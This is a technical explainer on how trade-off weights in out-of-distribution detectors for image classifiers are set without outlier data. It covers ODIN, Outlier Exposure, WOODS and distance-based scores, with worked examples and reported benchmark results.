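# Tuning trade-off weights in out-of-distribution detectors without out-of-distribution data

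## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what has to be tuned

Out-of-distribution detection means spotting, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. An image classifier assigns every picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows something not on the list, and often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier and flags those pictures so that a person or another system can handle them. Nearly all modern detectors contain one or more numbers that somebody has to set beforehand, but setting them well would take examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has in advance.

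### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Data from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from other sources or classes are out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and kept the other 20 classes for testing. Apples were among the 80, so a new photograph of an apple is ID for this network, while a photograph of a red pepper, which belongs to one of the other 20 classes, is OOD. The network's outputs for the pepper were much like its outputs for the apple. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists leaving classes out as one simple way to obtain outliers.

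The pepper is an example of near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data. Far-OOD data, such as random noise or pictures of digits, are plainly different. Near-OOD data are much harder to detect. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, the detector of Liang and colleagues wrongly accepted 81.1% of the images from the 20 left-out classes and 1.2% of the images made of Gaussian noise.

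The line between near and far is partly a convention. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort outlier datasets by content when the ID data are CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Other photographs of objects count as near, while digits, textures and scenery count as far. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover a great deal, they found sorting by content too ambiguous. They instead grouped the outlier datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near" on ImageNet means something closer to "hard".

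### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with larger values meaning more suspicious, and flags the input when S(x) reaches a threshold τ. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns its raw outputs (logits) into one probability per class, and an input is suspicious if its highest probability is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2017, and researchers still compare new methods against it. Many papers reverse the score so that larger values mean more familiar, but this makes no substantive difference.

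The threshold τ is easy to set by scoring some spare ID data and choosing the value below which 95% of the scores fall. The detector's usefulness depends on how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs, and researchers mostly report two measures of this. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

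To compute both by hand, suppose six ID inputs score 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60, and four OOD inputs score 25, 55, 70 and 90.

| OOD score | ID scores below it (of 6) | Accepted when the cut-off is just above 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | yes |
| 55 | 5 | yes |
| 70 | 6 | no |
| 90 | 6 | no |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD input has the higher score in 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only six ID inputs, that means all six, so the threshold must be just above 60. Two of the four OOD inputs score below it, so FPR95 is 50%.

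If the ID score of 60 were 50, with the other scores unchanged, AUROC would rise modestly to 22/24, or 91.7%, but FPR95 would drop to 25%, because the threshold could move below the outlier at 55. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs that look most suspicious, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs.

FPR95 figures from different papers aren't always comparable, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, that would be two of six, or 33%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

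FPR95 and AUROC can give quite different impressions on real data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, and reported the best result for each outlier dataset. The best FPR95 was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs but 65.0% on their own set of 655 ImageNet validation images that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best AUROC on those 655 images was 84.2%, which seems respectable even though about two in three of the outliers went undetected. A detector that does well on far-OOD data can also do badly on near-OOD data. *RankOOD* (2025) lists a detector that, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, reaches an AUROC of 98.21% on handwritten digits but only 43.85% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing.

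ID accuracy, the share of ID inputs that the classifier assigns to the right class, is measured separately from detection performance. A post-hoc detector uses a trained classifier's outputs or activations and leaves the classifier unchanged, so it cannot affect ID accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, every post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 has the same ID accuracy, 95.06%. Methods that alter training can change it substantially. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, one such method, UDG, achieved 68.11%, compared with 86.37% for ordinary training. Recent papers on training methods, including *AOE* (2026), therefore report ID accuracy in a separate column beside the detection results.

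### Where a trade-off weight can sit

A trade-off weight is a number that sets how much one term counts against another, and it can enter at two points. Some methods put it in the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = L(classification) + λ · L(detection)

The first term rewards correct classification of ID data, and the other rewards behaviour that should help detection, such as low confidence on a collection of outlier images in the method known as Outlier Exposure. A larger λ may buy better detection at the price of ID accuracy, and every new value of λ means training the network again. Other methods leave the network as it is and put the weight in a sum of detection scores:

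S(x) = S₁(x) + α · S₂(x)

Here, changing α does not affect ID accuracy, and trying another value takes little compute because the two scores need to be computed only once. But α changes the order in which the detector ranks inputs, and adjusting the threshold later cannot fix a bad ranking.

### The tuning problem

In machine learning, hyperparameters are the settings that training does not learn. The standard way to choose them is to set aside part of the data as a validation set, try several values, and keep the one that performs best on that set. This works because the validation data resemble the test data.

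Only half of the validation data needed to tune a trade-off weight is available. A developer can use held-out ID data to measure how much accuracy falls as λ increases, but has no validation set resembling the test outliers to measure how much detection improves. Future outliers may be peppers, noise, or something nobody has thought of. The developer can collect some outliers and tune λ on them. The resulting value is best for those outliers, but it is unknown whether it suits others.

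Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that a ready-made outlier set may not fit, because what counts as OOD depends on the trained model as well as the subject matter, and that collecting realistic outliers can be costly or infeasible. They also tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets, one at a time, and measured FPR95 on a range of test sets. The results varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change.

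### How the early detectors got their settings

ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, adds two steps to the softmax baseline. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and shifts every pixel of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. It then uses the new top probability as its score. High scores indicate familiar inputs.

Neither T nor ε looks like a trade-off weight, but the paper's own approximations show that both act as one. For large T the score grows with

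U₁ − U₂ / (2T)

where U₁ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps to separate them. At equal U₁ they also tend to have a larger U₂, and because U₂ enters with a minus sign it works against the separation. Raising T shrinks the weight on the harmful term. Once that weight is close to zero there is nothing more to gain, and indeed the improvement levelled off above a temperature of about 100. For small ε, the logarithm of the score after the pixel shift is roughly

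log S(x) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x)‖₁

which is a sum of two detection scores with ε in the place of α. The added score measures how steeply the confidence responds to changes in the pixels, and ID images tend to have the steeper response. When ε is too large the approximation fails and detection gets worse, so ε has a best value somewhere in between.

To find the values, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then measured performance on the remaining images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, FPR95 fell from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. The tuning and test images were different but came from the same outlier source, an advantage that a detector in actual use does not have.

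The paper responds to this objection by saying that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". The supporting experiment tuned on one dataset and tested on the others. For a DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results. The seventh, cropped pictures of scenes, raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%. That is still far below the baseline's 40.7%, but an error rate that nearly doubles is hard to call unimportant. The test was also easy, because it included resized Tiny ImageNet and scene images, which Zhang and colleagues later dropped from their benchmark because visible artifacts made them trivial to detect.

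*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) appeared a year after ODIN and proposed a detector with explicit weights. At each chosen layer ℓ of the network, the detector computes the average activation of every class and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new input to the nearest average. This distance takes account of how widely the activations spread in each direction. Its negative is a familiarity score Mℓ(x), and the final score is the weighted sum Σ αℓ Mℓ(x). Lee and colleagues obtained one weight per layer by fitting a logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, to 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same outlier dataset on which they then tested the detector.

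They remarked that tuning on OOD samples is often impossible, so they repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. This made little difference in many cases but a large one in others. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of house numbers as outliers, the share of outliers caught at the 95% threshold fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's share fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% of the plain softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune.

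*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tunes both ODIN settings without outliers. It replaces the fixed temperature with a divisor that the network learns. Each logit becomes a quotient hᵢ(x)/g(x), where g is a small extra output trained with the rest of the network on ID data alone. The rationale is that an ordinary classifier outputs the probability of a class *given* that the input is familiar. If the joint probability of "familiar and a cat" is 0.09 and the probability of "familiar" is 0.1, the classifier outputs a confident 0.9. Splitting the quotient should recover the two low numbers, so the detector uses either the largest hᵢ(x) or g(x) as its score. Hsu and colleagues concede that nothing in the training forces h and g to take on these meanings, and they tested several forms of h to see how often this happens.

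For ε, they tried six values and kept the one with the highest total score on held-out ID images. This rule uses no OOD images, but it relies on the earlier observation that the pixel shift raises ID scores more than OOD scores, and it will give a poor value wherever that isn't true.

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues object in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019, revised after *Generalized ODIN* appeared) that Hsu and colleagues tuned ε on the same ID images they used for testing, which may have inflated the results. They add that the method sometimes lowers classification accuracy by a few percentage points. Zhang and colleagues later confirmed the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-100, Generalized ODIN raised far-OOD AUROC from the softmax baseline's 77.76% to 85.67%, but ID accuracy fell from 77.25% to 74.46%. On the full ImageNet it also lost accuracy, and its near-OOD AUROC was 70.77%, against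 76.02% for the baseline.

Many later post-hoc detectors again needed outliers to tune their settings. Among those Mondal and colleagues examined, ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, has one number to tune, VRA has three and PLF has seven.

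## Weights inside the training loss

When the trade-off weight λ is part of the training loss, it multiplies a term added to the classification loss. Many methods compute this term, L(outlier), on a collection of outliers so that the network learns to respond differently to them.

### Outlier Exposure

The best-known method of this kind is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They take a trained image classifier and continue its training for ten more passes through the data, now with outlier images mixed in. The labelled ID images contribute the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An outlier x′ has no correct class, so it contributes the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the K classes and the network's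 output:

L(outlier) = −(1/K) · Σ log p_c(x′)

where p_c(x′) is the probability of class c. This term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, 1/K. The detector is still the softmax baseline, but the network has now had practice at being unsure.

Suppose there are three classes, and the network gives an outlier the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The outlier term is then 2.03. Its lowest possible value is 1.10, when the probabilities are equal, so training can reduce it by at most 0.93. The weight λ sets how much this reduction counts relative to mistakes on familiar images. A familiar image whose correct class gets 0.90 adds only 0.11 to the loss.

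Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and λ = 1.0 for text. They settled on these values early in their experiments with a separate group of validation outliers, and chose them so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible. Then they kept the value fixed for every test set, whereas the creators of ODIN and of the Mahalanobis detector had tuned on each outlier source separately. With images scraped from the web as training outliers, average FPR95 on outlier datasets that the network had never seen fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. (These figures treat outliers as the positive class, so they are shares of ID images flagged.)

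So one rough value of λ was enough for large gains on many datasets. But choosing λ still relied on outliers, since the accuracy criterion can only rule out values that are too high. The gains also depended on which outliers were used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the training outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

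### Why a larger weight can cost accuracy

The outlier term flattens the network's output on some images while the classification term sharpens it on others, and both act on the same network. Shin and Chung (2024) work out the conflict in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*. They hold the features fixed, meaning the numbers f(x) that the network computes just before its last layer, and look at the last layer's weights for one class c. The gradient for these weights is

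average of f(x) · (p_c(x) − y_c) + λ · average of f(x′) · (p_c(x′) − 1/K)

where y_c is 1 if c is the correct class of the ID image x and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient.

In the three-class example, a familiar image that gets a probability of 0.90 for its correct class has the factor 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, which pushes the score of that class up. An outlier that gets 0.90 for the same class has the factor 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, which pushes the score down, with strength 0.28 when λ = 0.5. If the two images have similar features, their combined effect is to push the score down, because 0.28 is much larger than 0.10. Doubling λ doubles the outlier's push and doesn't change the familiar image's. If λ is large enough, training can make the model give nearly the same output for all images.

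Rare classes are most at risk, because few ID images push their scores up. Shin and Chung used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Early in training, outliers contributed more to the gradient than ID images did for the three rarest classes.

Their baseline was logit adjustment, a standard correction that favours rare classes during training. Adding Outlier Exposure to it lowered accuracy from 77.30% to 75.32% overall, and from 64.18% to 57.93% on the rarest third of the classes. But the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of house-number outliers also fell, from 52.64% to 17.92%. They also trained with five values of λ between 0.01 and 1.0 on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Small values gave better accuracy but worse detection than large ones.

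That trade-off is clear, but the same paper contains a counterexample. Without logit adjustment, adding Outlier Exposure on long-tailed CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 72.65% to 74.85%, and the rarest classes gained the most. The gradient argument therefore shows where the two terms can conflict, but it isn't enough to predict the net effect on accuracy. Logit adjustment is meant to give rare classes a clear margin, and a term that flattens outputs probably harms that margin more than it harms a classifier that already does poorly on those classes.

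Shin and Chung propose removing the outliers from the gradient. Their extra loss term enlarges the features of ID images, and the outliers only influence the running averages that the network uses to normalise its activations. This gave 78.73% accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10, better than logit adjustment alone, and better detection than Outlier Exposure. The new term still has a weight. As they raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, accuracy fell on both long-tailed CIFAR datasets, while AUROC barely changed once the weight was above 0.2.

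### The weight as a ratio of outliers to familiar inputs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) give λ a more definite meaning in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose that a share p(i) of all inputs is in-distribution and a share p(o) is out-of-distribution, and that a network learns to tell the two apart. Its expected loss is

p(i) · (average loss on ID inputs) + p(o) · (average loss on outliers)

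Dividing the loss by p(i) does not change which network is best, and it leaves a weight of λ = p(o)/p(i) on the outliers. Training with λ = 1 means assuming that outliers are as common as familiar inputs, and training with λ = 0.1 means assuming one outlier for every ten familiar inputs. The number of outlier images in a training batch does not affect this assumed ratio, because each term in the loss is an average.

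The value of λ should not matter for a network trained only to separate ID from OOD inputs. Let r be the ratio of the ID density to the training-outlier density at an input x. The ideal network outputs r/(r + λ) as the probability that x is ID. This probability increases with r for any positive λ, so changing λ does not change the ranking of inputs, and AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

Outlier Exposure is different, because one output has to serve both classification and detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network gives class y the probability

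r/(r + λ) · p(y | x, familiar) + λ/(r + λ) · 1/K

The second part is the same for every class, so λ does not change which class has the highest probability, and a perfect network would lose no accuracy. Any drop in accuracy from Outlier Exposure must come from finite data, limited capacity or imperfect training, which may be why the drop varies so much between experiments.

The ranking of inputs, however, does depend on λ. If m is the highest class probability that an ideal ordinary classifier would give, the Outlier Exposure score ranks inputs by

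r/(r + λ) · (m − 1/K)

with larger values meaning more familiar. Take ten classes and two inputs. Input A has r = 4 and m = 0.6, so it looks like ID data but its class is unclear. Input B has r = 1 and m = 1.0, so its class is clear but it looks as much like an outlier as like ID data. At λ = 0.1, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.82. At λ = 2, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.30, and the order has flipped. A small λ makes the score rely mostly on the classifier's confidence, and a larger one gives more say to the resemblance to the training outliers.

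The ratio explains what λ does inside the loss, but it doesn't show how to choose λ. Setting λ to the expected frequency of outliers in use, such as λ ≈ 0.01 for one input in a hundred, isn't a reliable method. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on that frequency, and r describes the outliers in the training collection, which may look nothing like the ones that turn up later.

### What happens when the weight changes

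Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks with five values of λ, using OpenImages photographs as training outliers. These are their results for Outlier Exposure with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. FPR95 here is the share of outliers accepted, and the mean excludes OpenImages.

| λ | ID accuracy (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (%) | FPR95 on OpenImages test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
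| 0.1 | 95.36 | 14.34 | 48.37 | 12.60 |
| 0.25 | 95.31 | 16.17 | 51.77 | 7.74 |
| 0.5 | 95.27 | 15.98 | 53.06 | 4.85 |
| 1.0 | 95.06 | 15.20 | 54.05 | 3.46 |
| 2.0 | 95.19 | 15.98 | 55.99 | 1.67 |

They call the differences minor, with no clear favourite, which is fair for accuracy and the mean. But the last two columns show that as λ rises, the network gets steadily better at detecting new images from the source of its training outliers and steadily worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD. The 7.6-point rise on CIFAR-100 is well beyond chance variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.61 points at λ = 1. A developer who tuned λ on held-out OpenImages photographs would choose 2.0, the worst of the five values for CIFAR-100 images.

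This may be because, in the formula above, a low λ relies more on the classifier's confidence, which seems to work better on near-OOD images than a separate ID-versus-outlier output. In a related experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier and such an output on shared features. On CIFAR-100, the separate output did worse, accepting 77.50% of the images as ID, while the classifier's confidence accepted 58.61%. On house numbers it did much better, accepting 4.65% against 28.00%.

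With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, λ matters far more:

| λ | ID accuracy (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) | FPR95 on house numbers (%) | FPR95 on smooth noise (%) | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.28 | 52.35 | 70.29 | 56.15 | 82.44 |
| 0.25 | 76.96 | 46.40 | 60.70 | 48.89 | 83.01 |
| 0.5 | 77.22 | 36.43 | 53.12 | 4.62 | 82.86 |
| 1.0 | 77.19 | 35.03 | 47.36 | 0.08 | 84.64 |
| 2.0 | 76.95 | 33.25 | 37.04 | 1.70 | 83.28 |

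A small λ badly hurts detection of far-OOD data that should be easy. Near-OOD detection is poor at every value. Nearly three quarters of the drop in the mean between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.0 comes from two sets of artificial noise, so the mean would vary much less with λ on a benchmark of photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default. This seems sensible, but the smaller differences in the table are not very reliable. For instance, the 0.08% on smooth noise at λ = 1 came from a lucky run, since the average over five random seeds was 5.15%. The differences in the mean between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 are much too large for luck to explain.

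Accuracy barely changed with λ in either table, but it did change in the experiments of Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes a method that concentrates on training outliers close to the boundary with the ID data. They chose λ = 0.5 from four candidates because it gave the lowest mean FPR95 on validation outliers. These outliers included handwritten digits, noise and a differently processed version of the images used as training outliers. They deliberately ignored ID accuracy when choosing λ, arguing that anyone who needs higher accuracy can use a larger model or even a separate network for classification.

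They then varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. At the chosen value of 0.5, mean ID error was 5.98% and mean FPR95 was 0.92%. Lowering λ to 0.1 cut ID error to 5.02% but raised FPR95 to 1.08%. With no outlier term (λ = 0), classification error was also low, but detection was much worse.

Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 misclassifies 96 fewer of every 10,000 familiar images and accepts 16 more of every 10,000 outliers. Even if outliers were as common as familiar inputs, λ = 0.5 would be better only if accepting an outlier did more than six times the harm of misclassifying a familiar image. That may well be true in a hospital but not in a photo app. Hofmann and colleagues' selection rule could not account for this difference because it was based on only one of the two types of error.

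The trade-off also depends on the test sets. Hofmann and colleagues used six, and nearly all the methods they compared detected every outlier in two of them. They suspect that image artifacts make those two too easy. On a set of simple geometric shapes, which ought to be easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, their detector accepted 40.81% of the outliers. It is unknown how λ affects such errors.

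More recent work uses large pretrained models, where the loss may need a further weight to keep training from damaging the model's existing abilities. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can classify without further training. An existing method, LoCoOp, adapts CLIP using a few images per class and an outlier term computed on image patches that don't match the class. On five harder tests, this adaptation made detection worse, raising mean FPR95 from 45.39% to 56.11%.

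Li and colleagues add a term that penalises departures from untrained CLIP's outputs. For each image, they multiply the original loss by 1 − u and the new term by λu, where λ = 0.3 and u is the highest class probability that untrained CLIP gives the image. The new term's weight is therefore 2.7 times that of the original loss when u = 0.9, but only 0.13 times when u = 0.3.

This brought mean FPR95 on the harder tests back down to 46.24%, still no better than leaving CLIP untrained. On the standard ImageNet tests, with one training image per class, mean FPR95 was 38.34%, compared with LoCoOp's 40.54%. The method's ID accuracy was about a point lower than LoCoOp's, at 66.7% against 67.6% with one image per class and 70.3% against 71.4% with sixteen, although Li and colleagues write that it maintains superior ID accuracy. They report these accuracies only at the chosen λ. Their sweep of λ from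 0 to 0.5 covers detection performance, which dipped at λ = 0.1. They attribute the dip to a weak pull towards CLIP, which they say leaves the model stuck between two good solutions.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A limit such as "accuracy may fall by at most half a point" is much easier for a developer to choose than a weight such as λ = 0.5. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) presents WOODS, a method built around limits of this kind. The developer sets the maximum share of ID inputs that the detector may flag (*a*) and the maximum classification error (*e*). Training then minimizes the number of outliers the network accepts while keeping within both limits.

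WOODS uses "wild" data, the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, so it doesn't need a clean collection of outliers. An unknown share π of the wild inputs are outliers. Training minimises the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, while the limit on false alarms prevents the detector from simply rejecting everything. Suppose that π is 10%, and that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and half of the outliers. It then accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of the wild data. If the limit prevents it from flagging more ID inputs, it can lower this figure only by rejecting more outliers.

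To find the weights, Katz-Samuels and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, an established technique for optimisation under constraints. Each limit gets a multiplier and a penalty strength. For the limit on classification, the weight on the classification loss at any moment is

multiplier + penalty × (current loss − limit)

or zero if this is negative. With a multiplier of 1, a penalty of 10 and a loss 0.05 above its limit, the weight is 1.5. If the loss is 0.1 or more below the limit, the weight is zero and training can concentrate on the other terms. After each pass through the data, the algorithm raises the multiplier if the network is over the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. If the excess is larger than a set tolerance, it also increases the penalty. Because the weight is now on the classification term, it works like the inverse of λ, and 1.5 corresponds to λ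 ≈ 0.67.

On CIFAR-100, Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an average FPR95 that is 48.10 percentage points lower than a strong baseline trained only on ID data, and 7.36 points lower than Outlier Exposure. Much of the first gap comes from training their method on additional data that includes outliers.

WOODS lets a developer set the accuracy side of the trade-off using only labelled ID data. The developer can take the error of an ordinary classifier, add the increase they can tolerate, and use the sum as the limit. Error rates change in steps, which gradient methods can't handle, so in practice the algorithm limits a smooth loss measured on the training images. The developer still has to check accuracy on held-out data.

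The detection side still needs outliers in the wild data, though nobody has to label them. Preferably they are not too rare, because in the error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, the slack for detection is proportional to 1/π, where π is the fraction of outliers in the wild data. The slack is therefore ten times as large at π = 10% as it would be with pure outliers. The bound also covers only outliers from the same source as those in the wild data. A system that has not yet been deployed has no wild data, so its developers have to create a mixture of ID and OOD images themselves. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, combines held-out plant photographs with pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of outliers for ImageNet classifiers, which again raises the question of whether the chosen outliers are the right ones. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* also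 reports that the ratio of ID to OOD images in the mixture is an important factor in performance, and that the solver introduces its own penalty weights and tolerances.

A limit on accuracy loss also helps only when the choice of λ noticeably affects accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Bitterwolf and colleagues, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points across a twentyfold range of λ, so a tolerance of half a point would have allowed every value. Yet the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted ranged from 48% to 56%, and a developer could not have used ID accuracy to identify the better values of λ.

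## Weights that combine two detection scores

In a post-hoc score of the form S₁(x) + α · S₂(x), the weight α cannot lower ID accuracy, but the detector can still reject ID inputs. A threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs rejects the other 5% whatever α is. Changing α affects which ID inputs are rejected and how many outliers are accepted. At α = 0 only the first score counts, and as α grows the ranking approaches that of the second score alone.

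### The weight as a ratio of costs

Confidence alone can miss outliers completely. Suppose a classifier has learned ten of eleven classes. One input has a 1% chance of belonging to the eleventh class and a 9.9% chance of belonging to each of the others. A second input has a 90% chance of belonging to the eleventh and a 1% chance of belonging to each of the others. The classifier can only divide its probability among the ten classes it knows, so it gives each of them 10% for both inputs, and the softmax baseline scores them the same.

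Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, use a case of this kind to argue for a second score. They join OOD detection to selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Their objective has three costs that add up to 1:

c(error) · (share of ID inputs accepted but misclassified)
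+ c(reject) · (share of ID inputs rejected)
+ c(miss) · (share of outliers accepted)

The best decision for a single input follows from comparing the expected cost of accepting it with the expected cost of rejecting it. Let m be the highest class probability and r the ratio of the ID density to the outlier density at that input. The detector should reject when

c(error) · (1 − m) + c(miss) · (1/r) > c(reject)

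The left side is a weighted sum of two scores, with α = c(miss)/c(error). If an error costs 0.5, a rejection 0.2 and a miss 0.3, the detector rejects any input that scores above 0.2. An input with m = 0.95 and r = 1 scores 0.025 + 0.3 = 0.325, so the detector rejects it even though the classifier is 95% confident. An input with m = 0.55 and r = 20 is almost certainly in-distribution (ID), but it scores 0.225 + 0.015 = 0.24, and the detector rejects it because the classifier would probably get it wrong. An input with m = 0.9 and r = 5 scores 0.11, so the detector accepts it. FPR95 and AUROC don't distinguish between the last two cases, since they count every rejected ID input as equally bad.

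So α has a clear meaning here, but using the rule requires knowing two things about the outliers. One is r, which measures how common future outliers are around each possible input compared with familiar data. The other is the overall share of outliers among the inputs in use, which the three costs must take into account. Narasimhan and colleagues let the developer state the relative cost of accepting an outlier and a limit on the share of inputs the detector may reject, which is easier than naming three costs, but the rule still requires r.

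When only ID data are available, Narasimhan and colleagues replace r with an existing detection score. The rule is then optimal only if that score equals the density ratio. A score can rank inputs well but have a completely different scale from the ratio, and then α no longer expresses a ratio of costs.

The results vary a lot with the choice of second score. The tests measured the penalty for the remaining errors across rejection rates, with outliers making up half of the test data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, using the overall size of the features as the second score beat the softmax baseline on every outlier dataset. On ImageNet, with a different network, the same second score did worse than the baseline on all eight outlier datasets. A second score that measures how far the features depart from their usual directions beat the baseline on five of the eight and did worse on three.

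They also tried learning r from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, like the wild data that WOODS uses. This helped mainly when the outliers in the mixture came from the same source as the test outliers. In that case, the learned version did better than the version based on feature size, which uses no outliers, on five of seven datasets, although outliers made up only a tenth of the mixture. When the sources differed, the version based on feature size did better in seven of ten comparisons.

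### The nearest distance and the variance of the distances

Most combined detectors have no cost interpretation, and their developers choose α by trial. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes one such detector. It starts from Mahalanobis++, a 2025 refinement of the Mahalanobis detector that first rescales each feature vector to length one. The Mahalanobis++ score is the smallest of the squared distances d_c from the input to the class means.

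Kim and Yoon noticed that the remaining distances carry information too. A familiar image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely. An outlier tends to be more evenly far from all of them. They therefore subtract the variance of the distances across classes:

S(x) = min d_c(x) − α · Var d_c(x)

(Their paper reverses the sign, so that larger values mean more familiar.)

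The second term can correct mistakes made by the first. Suppose there are four classes, and a familiar input has distances 20, 60, 60 and 60, while an outlier has distances 18, 28, 28 and 38. By the nearest distance alone, the outlier looks slightly more familiar. But its variance is only 50, while the familiar input's is 300. The combined score ranks the two correctly when 20 − 300α is below 18 − 50α, which means α must be above 0.008. Every pair that the nearest distance ranks wrongly has such a threshold if the familiar input has the larger variance. If the outlier has the larger variance, raising α increases the error.

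On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the nearest distance alone had an AUROC of 87.75%, the variance alone 59.91%, and the combination 88.64%. Adding a weak score can evidently still help, but the effect can vary widely between outlier types. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the variance term cut the share of handwritten digits that the detector accepted from 28.68% to 8.87%, but raised the share of house-number images it accepted from 60.15% to 83.94%. Kim and Yoon had chosen α for this network using Tiny ImageNet photographs.

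### Why the weight has units

They chose α separately for each network, using validation outliers, and got values from 0.015 to 0.1. Some of this spread is unrelated to the outliers. Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that d_c is a squared length, so its variance is a length to the fourth power. Subtracting one from the other therefore requires α to have the unit 1/length².

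The consequence shows up when something stretches every length in the feature space by a factor λ. The distances grow by λ² and their variance by λ⁴, so the score becomes

λ² · min d_c − α · λ⁴ · Var d_c = λ² · (min d_c − αλ² · Var d_c)

The factor λ² in front multiplies every score equally, so it does not affect the ranking. Inside the brackets, α has become αλ², so the ranking depends on this product rather than on α alone.

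Here are the two inputs from the four-class example again, before and after all lengths double, with α = 0.005 throughout:

| Input | Nearest distance | Variance | Score at α = 0.005 | Nearest distance ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 300 | 18.5 | 0.067 |
| Outlier | 18 | 50 | 17.75 | 0.36 |
| Familiar, lengths doubled | 80 | 4,800 | 56 | 0.017 |
| Outlier, lengths doubled | 72 | 800 | 68 | 0.09 |

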